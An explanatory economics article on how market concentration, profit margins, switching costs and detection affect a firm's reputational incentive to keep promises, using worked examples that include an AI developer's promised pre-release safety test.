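# Does market concentration strengthen or weaken a firm's reputational incentive to keep its promises?

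## How can reputation make a firm keep a promise?

A firm's reputational incentive to keep a promise is the future profit it expects to lose if customers see it break the promise, weighed against what it saves by breaking it. Economists use the idea to explain why sellers deliver quality that buyers cannot check in advance and courts cannot easily enforce. They disagree about how the incentive varies with market concentration, the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market's sales or users. A dominant firm has more profit and a more valuable name at stake than a firm with many rivals, but its disappointed customers have fewer alternatives. The question also applies to frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available, because they make safety promises, which are public statements of what they will or will not do to limit the risks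 of their models.

Suppose that one such developer has promised to put every new model through a safety test before release. The test takes staff, computing time and several weeks in which the model earns nothing. No customer's contract mentions it and no statute requires it. MacLeod (2006), in *Reputations, Relationships and the Enforcement of Incomplete Contracts*, notes that lawyers define a contract as a promise with a legal remedy if it is broken. The developer's promise has no such remedy, but the loss of a good name can take the place of legal liability. MacLeod adds that reputation need not follow the physical quality of what a firm sells. Here, whether the developer has kept its word depends on whether it ran the test, not on whether the model does damage.

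### The promise-keeping condition

The threat of a bad reputation makes a firm keep its promise when breaking it would save no more than the discounted value of a good reputation minus the discounted value of a bad one. Bar-Isaac (2004), in *Imperfect competition and commitment*, states this condition for any costly action that customers cannot observe when they buy.

Let *s* be the saving, *G* the profit per period of a firm with a good name, and *B* the profit per period of the same firm with a bad one. The discount factor δ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the firm gives to next period's profit relative to this period's. Assume that customers discover a breach at the end of the period and never trust the firm again. A good name is then worth δG + δ²G + δ³G and so on from the next period onwards, which adds up to δG/(1 − δ). A bad name is worth δB/(1 − δ). The condition becomes:

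s ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] × (G − B)

Suppose a period is the time between two releases, and the developer earns $100 million a period while customers trust it but would earn $70 million if they did not. Suppose also that skipping the test saves $40 million and δ is 0.8, so δ/(1 − δ) is 4. Breaking the promise would cost the developer 4 × ($100 million − $70 million) = $120 million in future profit, three times the saving, so it runs the test.

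If customers who distrust the developer have almost nowhere else to go, so that *B* is $95 million, the future loss shrinks to 4 × 5 = $20 million and the developer skips the test. It does so even though it earns as much as before while trusted and much more once distrusted. The firm's incentive to keep its promise comes from the part of its profit that depends on being trusted, not from its total profit. Patience also matters. With *B* back at $70 million, a developer whose discount factor falls below about 0.57, perhaps because it is short of cash, would also rather have the $40 million now.

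The simplest published version is in Cabral (2005), *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, which considers a single seller whose product works only if the seller spends *e* on effort. Buyers pay 1 for a working product and nothing for a broken one, and after one failure they stop buying for good. Skipping the effort therefore saves e, while a seller with a good name earns 1 − e per period and one with a bad name earns zero. With these values, the condition above becomes δ ≥ e. The seller has no competitors in this model and keeps its promise because buyers can do without the product. This is one reason to be wary of equating a lack of rivals with a lack of discipline.

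### Where market structure enters

Competition can affect *s*, *G* and *B*. Bar-Isaac attributes the effect on *s* to volume. If honest production costs more per unit, a firm that loses market share to rivals has fewer units to skimp on, so it saves less by cheating. *G* falls because rivals push down the price and take some of the sales. *B* falls for much the same reason, and often falls further than *G*, because customers who expect poor quality from one firm can buy from another.

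A fall in *s* or *B* makes the promise easier to keep, but a fall in *G* makes it harder. The table compares the developer above with two versions of the same firm that face stronger competition and have lower values of all three quantities. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and δ is still 0.8.

| Market | Saving (*s*) | Profit if trusted (*G*) | Profit if distrusted (*B*) | Future loss, 4 × (*G* − *B*) | Keeps promise? |
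|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 40 | 100 | 70 | 120 | Yes |
| Competition hits the distrusted firm hardest | 30 | 60 | 20 | 160 | Yes, by a wider margin |
| Competition hits the trusted firm hardest | 30 | 25 | 20 | 20 | No |

So the sign of the effect depends on which profit falls faster, which cannot be determined by counting rivals. But a distrusted firm can always shut down, so *B* cannot stay below zero. Once *B* reaches zero, further competition can only reduce *G*, and at some point the trusted firm has too little to lose by breaking its promise. Keeping a promise therefore requires some margin, which economists call the quality premium, over the cost of honest production.

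The saving does not always shrink with market share either. A safety test costs roughly the same whether a model has a thousand users or a hundred million, and the few weeks of delay may hurt a developer more when a rival is about to release. Competition could therefore leave *s* unchanged, or even raise it, for a promise to run such tests.

*B* also depends on how easily a firm can abandon a bad reputation. In Cabral's model, a seller that could adopt a new name for free would cheat and then change its name, so buyers who understood this would never pay for quality. Trust is possible only if the cost of launching a name, *A*, exceeds e/δ. A well-known company that cannot change its identity faces a lower *B* than an obscure one that can.

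### Concentration, market power and switching costs

People often use "competition" for several different features of a market, and each of them bears on the condition differently.

Concentration describes only how sales are divided among sellers. The usual measure is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage market shares. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) gives the example of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, for an HHI of 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. The index approaches zero when there are many small firms and reaches 10,000 when one firm makes every sale. American antitrust agencies generally regard a market with an HHI between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated and one above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

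The result depends on how the analyst defines the market. Snyder (2024), in *The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, recalls that Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, told Congress in July 2020 that Amazon had less than 1 percent of a $25 trillion market. Amazon's share would be far larger in a narrower market, such as online shopping in one country.

Market power is a firm's ability to keep price above cost without losing most of its customers. It does not always accompany concentration, and Eeckhout (2020) argues that concentration indices can be misleading measures of it. The markup, which is the ratio of price to marginal cost (the cost of one more unit), is a more direct measure, and Truth on the Market's *Are Markups Really SO Bad?* (2023) recommends using it instead. Suppose two firms sell an identical product and either could supply every buyer. Their market has an HHI of at least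 5,000, but if each keeps undercutting the other, price falls to cost and neither has any market power. *G* is then zero, so neither firm has a reason to protect its name.

Switching costs are what a customer loses in money, time or function by changing supplier. Her outside option is the best alternative if she leaves. After a broken promise, she leaves only if the outside option, minus the switching costs, is worth more to her than staying.

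Rob and Sekiguchi (2001), in *Product Quality, Reputation and Turnover*, model a concentrated market in which customers can easily switch firms. Two firms invest in quality that buyers cannot observe until they have used the product. In the equilibria they study, every customer buys from whichever firm currently has the good reputation, so the HHI is 10,000 in every period, the level of a monopoly. But if that firm's product falls below the quality that customers will tolerate, they all switch to the rival at once, and the firm sells nothing until the rival's quality also falls too low.

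For the reverse case, imagine fifty suppliers of accounting software to small clinics, each with 2 percent of the market. The HHI is 50 × 4 = 200. Each clinic has years of records in its supplier's format, and moving them would cost more than several years of payments for the software. A supplier that cuts corners on a promised security check will keep most of its clinics despite its forty-nine rivals. Farrell and Klemperer, in *Co-ordination and Lock-in*, describe how sellers in such markets compete hard for new customers, with introductory offers and price wars, because they will have power over those customers afterwards. A bad reputation could still hurt the supplier's sales to clinics that have yet to choose. How much it hurts depends on how many of those clinics there are, since the existing clinics keep *B* high.

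In the condition, market power tends to raise *G*, and switching costs tend to raise *B*. Concentration affects the incentive only through the saving and the two profits. Bar-Isaac similarly varies the number of rivals and how closely their products substitute for one another separately in his model, and finds that each has an ambiguous effect.

### What customers can find out

The condition so far assumes that customers always discover a breach. That is a reasonable simplification for an experience good, a product such as a restaurant meal whose quality the buyer learns only by using it. Even then, buyers can mistake an accident for a breach, because an honest seller's product sometimes fails. Cabral points out that no seller would survive if buyers left forever after any failure. Buyers can instead stop buying for a limited time, long enough to make cheating unprofitable, although honest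 sellers will sometimes lose business through bad luck.

A credence good is a product whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. A car owner who pays for a new part may never know whether the old one needed replacing. *Seller Reputation* (Bar-Isaac and Tadelis, 2008) discusses a related problem among experts, whose clients may be unable to tell afterwards whether the outcome was good or bad news. Such an expert may be tempted to do what the client expects, whether or not it is right.

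Poor detection weakens the incentive in a way that is easy to calculate. If customers discover a breach with probability *q*, the firm compares its saving with only that fraction of the loss:

s ≤ q × [δ/(1 − δ)] × (G − B)

In the starting case, skipping the promised test saved the developer $40 million and led to a future loss of $120 million. If customers have only a one-in-four chance of learning that the developer skipped the test, the expected loss drops to $30 million. That is less than the saving, so the developer skips the test even though the market has not changed. The test is somewhat like a credence good, because customers cannot tell from a model's good answers whether it went through the test.

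### Punishing conduct and judging character

Economists have two explanations for why customers would turn away from a firm that breaks a promise. Cabral distinguishes them by whether customers expect the firm to *do* something or believe it to *be* something.

In the first account, buying and selling is a repeated game. Customers know that the firm pursues profit, and the problem is moral hazard, the firm's temptation to save on effort that customers cannot see. Customers buy at a good price as long as the firm has behaved, and they stop buying or pay less once it has cheated. In the second account, customers are unsure what kind of firm they face. The problem is then at least partly adverse selection, meaning that customers cannot tell capable firms from incapable ones before buying, and they revise their beliefs after each outcome. Bar-Isaac and Tadelis illustrate the contrast with a chef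 who may or may not have talent and may or may not pay for fresh ingredients. Diners who stay away after a poor meal may be punishing the chef's choice of ingredients or may have lowered their opinion of the chef's talent, and in most real cases they are doing some of both.

Mailath and Samuelson (2013) use a small example in *Reputations in Repeated Games* to show why the distinction matters. Each period, a firm chooses high or low effort, and a new customer chooses a customised or a standard product without seeing that effort. The payoffs are as follows, with the firm's listed first.

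| | Customised product | Standard product |
|---|---|---|
| High effort | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Low effort | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Low effort raises the firm's payoff in the current period by 1, whatever the customer does. The customer wants the customised product only if she thinks high effort is at least as likely as low. If the game is played once, the firm chooses low effort, the customer chooses the standard product, and the firm gets a payoff of 1, although both sides could have done better.

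If the game repeats forever, a patient firm can earn any average payoff from 1 to 2. It may always exert high effort, because customers would respond to a lapse by going back to the standard product. But it may also always exert low effort. Nothing in the theory determines which will happen, and a long record of high effort is not in itself a reason for customers to expect more of it. The outcome depends on what customers have come to expect of one another and of the firm. Two markets with identical shares, margins and switching costs could therefore end up with quite different standards of honesty.

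Mailath and Samuelson then add a small chance that the firm is a committed type that always makes high effort. An ordinary firm can now imitate that type, and a good record becomes evidence about the firm. Each time the firm makes high effort when customers expected low effort, they raise their estimate that it is the committed type. After a limited number of these surprises, customers switch to the customised product, so a sufficiently patient firm can no longer get stuck with a payoff near 1.

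The promise-keeping condition applies under both accounts, but the gap between *G* and *B* arises differently. In a repeated game, the gap is as large as the punishment customers are prepared to carry out. When customers are judging character, it depends on how much one breach changes their minds, and so on how uncertain they were to begin with. Bar-Isaac and Tadelis count that uncertainty among the main determinants of how well reputation works, along with how fast buyers learn, the seller's discount factor and how sensitive demand is to reputation. Competition may affect the last of these most directly. It is central to Johannes Hörner's 2002 model, in which customers judge what type of firm they face and prices stay above cost even under perfect competition.

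## Why does keeping a promise require a profit margin?

A firm whose price only just covers its costs has no future profit to lose by breaking a promise. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, concluded that customers who want a firm to keep its promise must pay it more than it costs the firm to do so. They credit Adam Smith with an early version of the idea. He observed in 1776 that goldsmiths and jewellers earned more than other workmen of equal or greater skill, because customers trusted them with precious metals.

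### Why firms cheat at the competitive price

Klein and Leffler assume away every reason to keep a promise except the threat of losing customers. No court enforces the promise, and managers care only about the firm's wealth. Before buying, customers know each firm's price and costs, but they can tell only whether a product falls below some minimum quality. After buying, they share what they learn with every other customer at no cost. If a firm cheats one customer, no customer will trust it from the next period on, and it cannot re-enter the industry under a new name.

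Suppose that high quality costs $10 a unit, minimum quality costs $6, and a product sold as high quality has a price of $10. An honest firm breaks even in every period. A firm that passes off minimum quality as high quality makes $4 on each unit until its customers find out. It then loses all of them, but it would have made no profit from them by staying honest. Every firm would therefore cheat. Customers can work this out, so they refuse to pay more than $6, and firms supply only minimum quality, even though customers would detect all cheating and never buy from a cheater again.

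### The price that makes honesty pay

Let c_H and c_L be the unit costs of high and minimum quality, p the price, and r the interest rate per period. By cheating, the firm saves c_H − c_L on each unit. By staying honest, it keeps a profit of p − c_H per unit in every later period, and an endless stream of that amount is worth (p − c_H)/r. (A discount factor δ corresponds to an interest rate through δ = 1/(1 + r), so δ/(1 − δ) is simply 1/r.) Nobody pays a known cheat more than c_L, so the distrusted firm's profit, *B*, is zero. The promise-keeping condition becomes:

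c_H − c_L ≤ (p − c_H)/r

Solving for the price gives:

p ≥ c_H + r(c_H − c_L)

Shapiro derived this formula in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), a working paper he published in revised form in 1983. The last term is the quality premium, which equals the interest on the money the firm gives up by not cheating. Klein and Leffler call it "protection money" that customers pay to have the promise kept.

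If a unit costs $10 to make as promised and $6 to make when the firm cheats, and the interest rate is 10 percent, the price must be at least 10 + 0.1 × 4 = $10.40 for the firm to keep its promise. At that price, an honest firm earns 40 cents a unit in every period. Those earnings are worth $4 today, the same amount the firm would save per unit by cheating once. At a price of $10.30 they are worth only $3, so the firm cheats.

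A premium of 4 percent over cost may not seem like much, but it assumes that customers discover the cheating after one period. If they need *n* periods, the firm makes the saving *n* times before it loses them. Shapiro's analysis then gives:

p ≥ c_L + (1 + r)ⁿ × (c_H − c_L)

With *n* equal to 1, this is the same formula as before. With *n* equal to 5, the price must be at least 6 + 1.61 × 4, or about $12.44. The premium grows about sixfold, from $0.40 to $2.44, although the cheating lasts only five times as long, because the firm also loses its customers later. Shapiro also analyzes uncertain detection, using safety features as his example. If the chance of discovery is one in four, as in the earlier example, the premium must be four times as large as in the basic case, and the price rises to $11.60.

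The premium depends on several other conditions:

- **Minimum standards.** A firm that can get away with less has more to gain by cheating. If the law raised the minimum quality so that it cost $8 instead of $6, the premium would fall from 40 to 20 cents.
- **Frequency of purchase.** Customers who buy every ten years give a firm little reason to look after them. In the formula, a longer gap between purchases means a higher interest rate per period.
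- **Growth.** Klein and Leffler note that a firm expecting growth can make do with a smaller premium, since it has more future sales to protect. If customers expect an honest firm's sales to grow by 5 percent a period, a price of about $10.19 is enough.
- **A known end.** If everyone knows when a firm will stop trading, no premium will keep it honest in its last period. Customers then refuse to pay for high quality in that period, which leaves the firm with nothing to protect in the one before it, and so on back to the start. The unravelling does not occur if customers know that the firm will close some day but not when.

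The formula gives the lowest price at which a firm will be honest, but customers may not be willing to pay it. A customer who would pay $4.20 more for high quality than for minimum quality will choose the $6 product over the $10.40 one, even though the better product costs only $4 more to make.

A higher price also makes cheating more attractive, because the cheat collects it too. Klein and Leffler allow for this by letting a firm sell as much as it likes at the going price. A cheating firm has lower costs, so it expands. They show that a high enough premium still deters cheating unless the cheat can increase its output by a very large amount, which at an interest rate of 5 percent means more than twenty times the honest firm's output. Money is their example of a product for which the premium fails, because printing more costs almost nothing and a dishonest issuer could flood the market.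 They offer this as a reason why governments usually supply money.

### Where the profit goes when anyone can enter

If firms earn 40 cents a unit above cost, other firms should want to enter the industry. In an ordinary market, their entry would push the price back down to $10. In this market, entry can't push the price of high quality below $10.40, because customers know that a firm charging less would do better by cheating. They refuse to buy high quality from such a firm, which creates a price floor without any agreement among sellers.

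Klein and Leffler argue that firms compete away the profit by spending it on brand-name capital, assets that become worthless once customers stop trusting the firm's name, such as a costly sign or a luxurious carpet cut to fit one shop. Suppose a firm sells 1,000 units a period and earns a total premium of $400 a period, which is worth $4,000 at an interest rate of 10 percent. Competition leads the firm to spend $4,000 on a sign when it enters, so the premium gives it only a normal return on that investment. The sign then acts as collateral, because a firm that cheats saves $4,000 once but loses the $400 a period that was supposed to pay for the sign.

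Firms would rather spend the money on things that customers enjoy, since a comfortable shop makes the higher price easier to accept. Equipment can serve the same purpose if the firm cannot easily resell it. A firm that buys a specialised machine instead of renting it by the month loses more if its customers leave, so it needs a smaller premium to stay honest.

In Shapiro's account, a newcomer pays for its reputation through low introductory prices. Customers judge a firm by the quality it sold last period, so a firm without a record can charge only $6. If newcomers could charge more, cheats would enter, sell the minimum quality for one period and leave with a profit. An honest newcomer therefore spends $10 to make each unit, sells it for $6 and loses $4. From then on it can charge $10.40 and earn 40 cents a unit, a stream of profits worth exactly the $4 it lost.

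Free entry thus pushes the price down to the minimum that keeps firms honest. At $10.50, a new firm's later profits would be worth $5, more than its initial loss of $4, so new firms would enter. At $10.30, established firms would start to cheat. Only a price of $10.40 prevents both entry and cheating. Shapiro concludes that a good reputation need not give a firm market power or keep rivals out, and that a profitable firm may be earning the return on a reputation it paid for earlier. An accountant who left that reputation out of the firm's assets would overstate its rate of return.

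The premium is therefore not a monopoly rent, the extra profit that a firm earns by keeping output scarce. Rasmusen (1989), in *A Simple Model of Product Quality with Elastic Demand*, makes it easier to see how little the premium has to do with the number of firms. Each firm in his model pays a fixed cost to enter, and firms keep entering until each one's sales are just large enough to recover that cost. (The published note contains an error in discounting, by Rasmusen's own account, so the figures here use the formula above.)

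Suppose customers want 20,000 units at $10.40. If entry costs $4,000, each firm must sell 1,000 units to break even, so the market has room for twenty firms and an HHI of 500. If entry costs $40,000, each firm must sell 10,000 units, so the market has room for two firms and an HHI of 5,000. The price and the premium are the same in both markets. Each firm's incentive to keep its promise is also the same, because neither the saving nor the future profit on each unit has changed. The margin that the theory requires can therefore exist whether or not the market is concentrated.

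Promises that cost the same regardless of the number of customers are a partial exception. The frontier AI developer in the earlier example saves $40 million by skipping a safety test, and its discount factor of 0.8 corresponds to an interest rate of 25 percent. If it would earn nothing after losing its customers' trust, it needs a premium of $10 million a period on top of the cost of the test. That is $1 per customer for a developer with 10 million customers and $10 per customer for one with 1 million. At the same margin per customer, the larger developer therefore has more reason to run the test. This advantage comes from size rather than market share, since ten developers with 10 million customers each would all need only $1 per customer.

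### What customers need to know about costs

Customers can enforce the price floor only if they know what it is, and Rasmusen and Perri (2001) point out in *Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality* that this requires knowing the firm's costs. A high price may reflect a large margin or just an inefficient firm. Suppose customers believe that high quality costs $10 to produce, but this firm's actual cost is $10.30. At a price of $10.40, customers assume a margin of 40 cents when the real margin is 10 cents. The firm would need a margin of 43 cents to be honest, so it cheats.

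Klein and Leffler anticipated part of this problem and thought advertising could help. A firm that has visibly spent heavily on its name must expect a large margin on future sales, or it could not recover the money. On this view, an expensive commercial can reassure customers even if it contains no information about the product. It would even make sense for a firm to publicise the fee it paid a celebrity. Klein and Leffler also cite 1978 data showing that unbranded products had 7 percent of the regular aspirin market but only 1 percent of the children's aspirin market. They infer that parents pay more for assurance when a bad product would do more harm. The figures fit the theory, but they would look the same if parents were simply more responsive to advertising.

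Rasmusen and Perri's second objection is to the claim that competition uses up the profit. If every firm has the same costs and customers know them, spending on a sign gives customers no new information and no reason to switch. A newcomer attracts nobody, whether it matches the price or undercuts it, because customers do not expect it to deliver high quality. The firms that customers happen to trust therefore keep making profits indefinitely. Customers could also expect low quality from every firm, in which case no firm enters and customers never learn whether they were right.

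To explain the spending, Rasmusen and Perri suppose that firms differ in ways customers cannot see. For example, an efficient firm might make high quality for $10 a unit and an inefficient one for $12, while both can make minimum quality for $6. A price of $10.40 keeps the efficient firm honest. At that price, the inefficient firm would lose money on high quality, but it could earn $4.40 a unit by cheating for one period and then leaving. It would need a price of $12.60 to be honest.

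Customers could pay every firm $12.60, but that would be wasteful. Alternatively, efficient firms can distinguish themselves through conspicuous spending. If a firm must spend $4.40 per unit of sales before customers trust it, a cheat who stays for only one period just breaks even, so it has no reason to enter. An efficient firm earning 40 cents a period can recover the $4.40 over many years.

In this example, the spending uses up all of the efficient firm's profit only because both firms can make minimum quality at the same cost. If minimum quality cost the inefficient firm $7, spending $3.40 would be enough to keep that firm out, and efficient firms would keep some of their profit. Rasmusen and Perri therefore only partly rescue Klein and Leffler's account of brand-name capital, because some of the premium may remain as profit even when anyone can enter.

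### How competition for customers can destroy the margin

In the models so far, firms don't cut prices to win customers from one another, as real firms do all the time. *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality* (Kranton, 2003) adds this price competition and finds that high quality may then become impossible to sustain, even if customers detect all cheating and never forgive it.

In her model, two or more firms sell to a fixed number of customers, each of whom wants one unit per period. The firms announce prices, each customer chooses a firm, and each firm then decides what quality to make. Everyone learns the quality at the end of the period. If a firm cheats, customers never again pay it more than c_L.

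Kranton first calculates the lowest price at which all firms would be honest if all of them charged it. In the notation above, it is:

p* = c_H + r × (largest possible market share ÷ expected market share) × (c_H − c_L)

The new term is the ratio of market shares. A firm whose sales vary by chance is most tempted to cheat when it has unusually many customers, because it saves on all of them now and expects fewer later. A firm that normally serves a quarter of the market but sometimes serves half needs twice the premium it would need if its share were steady. With steady shares, the ratio is 1 and p* is $10.40, as before.

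If one firm charges $10.30 for a single period while the others stay at $10.40, Klein and Leffler's customers would refuse to buy from it because they would expect low quality. Kranton argues that they would be wrong. Cheating still saves the firm $4 a unit, whatever it charges today. The future profit it would lose depends on what it charges in later periods, when it expects to charge $10.40 again. By cheating, it would earn 10.30 − 6 = $4.30 a unit. By staying honest, it would earn 30 cents a unit now and keep future profits of 40 cents a unit each period, worth $4 today, which also comes to $4.30. Honesty and cheating are equally profitable, as they were at $10.40, and Kranton assumes that a firm stays honest when the two are equal. Customers can therefore believe the offer and benefit from the lower price.

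Whether the firm wants to make the offer depends on how many of the new customers stay. The table compares three cases for one of two firms that each start with 50 customers: it keeps its price, it attracts ten customers who all stay, or it attracts fifty of whom only ten stay.

| | Price stays at $10.40 | Cut to $10.30; all ten newcomers stay | Cut to $10.30; ten of fifty newcomers stay |
|---|---|---|---|
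| Customers this period | 50 | 60 | 100 |
| Customers in later periods | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| Saving from cheating now | $200 | $240 | $400 |
| Future profit lost by cheating | $200 | $240 | $240 |
| Can customers trust the firm? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Present value of honest selling | $220 | $258 | – |

If the price cut attracts ten lasting newcomers, it costs the firm $2 in current profit and brings in future profit worth $40, so the firm will certainly make the cut. If it attracts fifty newcomers and most of them will leave, the firm would rather cheat its customers while the newcomers are there. Customers can foresee this, so they do not come. Kranton's result therefore requires a price cut to raise current and future sales enough to make up for the lower price, without raising the ratio of current customers to expected future customers.

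When both conditions hold, every firm has a reason to undercut the others. A firm would gain by cutting any price above p*, and firms would cheat at any price below it, so only p* could last. But a firm can gain by cutting p* too, and if customers expect the cuts to continue, the future margin that made the promise believable is gone. Kranton concludes that there is then no equilibrium in which all firms keep producing high quality.

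Brand-name capital does not stop firms from cutting prices. A firm that must build capacity before it can serve more customers will still cut its price if the additional profit exceeds the cost of building. Concentration does not prevent price cutting either, since the argument holds with only two firms.

Switching costs can protect the premium. If customers would lose more by changing firms than they would save from a small price cut, the cut attracts nobody and firms have no reason to make it. But the same costs may keep customers from leaving a firm that cheats. Kranton avoids this problem by assuming that customers value high quality enough to switch anyway. Lock-in can therefore help preserve the profit a firm earns from being trusted while making that profit depend less on whether the firm keeps its promises.

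Bar-Isaac identifies another limit to the result. In Kranton's model, a firm that cheats earns nothing afterwards, however much competition it faces. The model therefore omits the benefit of competition lowering a distrusted firm's profit.

### Who can punish a price cut?

Kranton's result depends on assuming that firms and customers respond to past quality but not to past prices, so rivals do not retaliate against a firm for undercutting them and customers do not hold an earlier discount against it. Without that assumption, the premium could survive.

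First, firms may leave their prices alone if each knows that its rivals would respond to a price cut with a price war. Kranton acknowledges that such tacit collusion could hold the price at or above p*. Economists generally think that collusion is easier among a few firms than among many, so concentration could support promise-keeping in this way. It would do so by giving firms market power, and customers would pay higher prices as a result.

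Trade associations can restrain competition more openly. Kranton describes medieval German butchers' guilds that forbade their members to put worm-eaten meat in sausages or pump water into a carcass to make it heavier. European craft guilds also banned work after nightfall, required long holidays and limited the number of apprentices in each shop. She suggests that these limits on output may have protected the margins that made it worthwhile to obey the quality rules. The history fits her theory, but guilds also used inspections and fines, so we cannot tell how much higher margins contributed. Guilds also had an interest in claiming that less competition was good for customers.

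This kind of argument has little support in American antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers had banned its members from submitting competitive bids, arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe construction. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978. Kranton thinks the engineers' argument could be right in principle, although she accepts that higher prices would also do harm if they led some customers to go without.

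Customers can also punish a price cut themselves. *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen 1989), a longer draft of Rasmusen's published note, describes a market in which buyers stay with a firm until it changes its quality or price. They avoid a firm that has cut its price because they expect it to sell low quality from then on.

This expectation can be correct. If customers will abandon the firm for good after it charges $10.30, it has no future profit to protect. It can earn $4.30 a unit by cheating or 30 cents by being honest, so it cheats, as they expected. No firm therefore cuts its price, and the premium survives. In Kranton's model, customers instead expect the firm to go back to $10.40 and keep its reputation, and that expectation can be correct too.

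The dispute is therefore about what customers would believe, and the logic of the models cannot settle it. Shapiro had conceded that the customers in his 1983 article were not fully rational, because they expected newcomers to sell minimum quality when many newcomers sold something better. Kranton took this as a weakness. In his draft, Rasmusen defends the customers, arguing that a belief is hardly irrational if firms' behaviour confirms it. Kranton argues that customers who punish discounts are unrealistic, since they would be shunning a firm that had just sold them a good product for less. She seems to be right about small or temporary discounts, since shoppers do not usually desert a store because it held a sale.

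A price below the cost of honest production is more suspicious, but customers may still have trouble interpreting it, because it could come from a new firm building a reputation or an old firm preparing to exploit the one it has. Shapiro's honest newcomers, for example, sell a $10 product for $6 to earn a reputation. Vanin (2009), in *Competition, Reputation and Compliance*, finds that low and rising prices can also keep firms to their promises when a few firms compete and others may enter, provided that high quality matters enough to buyers.

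Some theory supports the idea that signalling protects margins. Daughety and Reinganum's *Imperfect Competition and Quality Signaling* finds that firms compete less fiercely on price when customers use prices to judge quality than when customers can observe quality directly. This kind of signalling also keeps prices above cost in Hörner's model.

To use prices this way, however, customers need the knowledge of costs that Rasmusen and Perri thought they lacked. Suppose a new technique reduces the cost of high quality from $10 to $9, while minimum quality still costs $6. The lowest trustworthy price falls by $1.10, to $9 + 0.1 × $3 = $9.30. A customer who hasn't heard about the technique may then take an honest firm for a cheat. A customer who has learned to expect falling costs may take a cheat for an honest firm.

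## Why can a monopolist's good name stop disciplining it?

Customers who are sure that a firm is good tend to blame an occasional failure on bad luck. A firm with no rivals can then put in less effort without much damage to its name. The basic models of the quality premium leave this problem out because they assume that a bad product proves the firm cheated.

The argument comes from labour economics. Holmstrom (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, considers a manager whose output depends on talent, effort and luck. Employers see only the output and pay him what they expect him to produce. He works hard early in his career because good results raise their estimate of his talent. Each new result matters less as his record grows, so his effort eventually falls to zero. If employers give their first impression the same weight as one year's results, an extra unit of output raises the next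 year's wage by half a unit in his first year, but by only one-eleventh of a unit in his tenth.

### How a monopolist's effort unravels

Mailath and Samuelson (2001), in *Who Wants a Good Reputation?*, study firms with a similar problem. A competent firm can choose high or low effort, while an inept firm can manage only low effort. Customers don't see a firm's type or effort, only results that are a noisy signal of both.

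Suppose a product is worth $100 to a customer if it works and nothing if it fails. It works with probability 0.9 under high effort and 0.6 under low effort. High effort costs the firm $3 per customer and adds $30 to the product's expected value. At first, customers think the firm is equally likely to be competent or inept, and they expect a competent firm to put in high effort. The firm has no rivals, so it charges the full expected value.

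Each success multiplies the odds that the firm is competent by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and each failure multiplies them by 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. After ten successes in a row, the odds are about 58 to 1, a probability of about 0.98. If the product then fails, the odds drop to about 14 to 1 and the probability to about 0.94. Customers who were willing to pay $89.49 will now pay $88.05, a fall of less than 2 percent.

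The firm's incentive depends on how much more it can charge after a success than after a failure. The table shows this price difference, calculated before rounding, for records of different lengths.

| Successes so far | Probability that the firm is competent | Price after another success | Price after a failure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | $78.00 | $66.00 | $12.00 |
| 5 | 0.88 | $87.58 | $79.65 | $7.93 |
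| 10 | 0.98 | $89.66 | $88.05 | $1.60 |
| 20 | over 0.999 | $89.99 | $89.96 | $0.03 |

With a discount factor of 0.8, a permanent difference of $1.60 would be worth about 4 × $1.60 = $6.40 today. High effort raises the chance of success by only 0.3, so after ten successes it is worth at most 0.3 × $6.40 = $1.92 per customer. That is less than the $3 it costs, so the firm stops making a high effort.

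Customers can foresee that a firm with ten successes will stop making an effort. They will therefore pay it only $60, because a competent firm that makes no effort is no better than an inept one. A firm with nine successes then has no reason to work for a tenth, and customers can foresee that too. The same reasoning applies at each earlier stage, so the firm makes no effort even at the start, when customers know least about it and a good result would have changed their opinion most.

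Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation in Markets*, explains why the unravelling goes further here than in Holmstrom's model. In Holmstrom's model, a talented manager produces more than an untalented one even when neither tries, so a reputation for talent stays valuable and is worth some early effort. A reputation for competence, however, is worth nothing once customers expect competent firms to slacken. This result applies to equilibria in which the firm does not choose its effort at random, and economists know less about other equilibria.

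The monopolist in this example earns more than $86 per customer after ten successes, even if it makes the effort. It has a lot to lose in principle, but one failure puts almost none of it at risk.

### What can keep a monopolist working

The unravelling happens only if customers become almost certain what kind of firm they are dealing with. An earlier paper by Mailath and Samuelson, *Your Reputation is Who You're Not, Not Who You'd Like to Be*, prevents that certainty by assuming that an inept firm could replace the competent one at any time. A competent firm then has to keep convincing customers that it has not been replaced.

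Suppose that each period there is a one-in-ten chance that new owners take over without customers noticing, and that half of new owners are inept. Then even an endless run of successes can't raise the probability that the firm is competent above about 0.87. A failure reduces it to about 0.61, which makes the next price $7.81 lower than it would be after another success. That is almost five times the difference the monopolist faced after ten successes when ownership never changed. Wolitzky shows that such a firm can keep exerting high effort forever if the effort costs little enough. But if the type of owner were drawn afresh every period, customers could learn nothing about the present owner from past results, and the incentive would disappear again.

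Short memories can preserve a monopolist's incentive to perform, as lasting doubt can. Mell (2011), in *Re-Thinking Reputation*, gives the example of a college whose new students each ask one of the last four graduates whether the teachers made an effort. The college gains 1 by shirking, but each of the next four students is then 25 percentage points less likely to work hard, and the college loses 2 for each student who doesn't. It keeps up its effort if its discount factor is above about 0.74. The college has no competitors, but its long record doesn't protect it from the consequences of shirking, because students ask only about the last four years.

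A firm's incentive to maintain quality also depends on how customers learn about it. In Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's 2013 model, which Wolitzky also presents, quality lasts and depends on past investment. If customers learn mainly from breakdowns that prove quality is low, a firm with an excellent name has the most to lose and invests the most. If they learn mainly from breakthroughs that prove quality is high, such a firm gains little from another breakthrough and invests the least. A monopolist's good name can therefore stop disciplining it when a failure has an innocent explanation, but not when a failure proves that quality is low.

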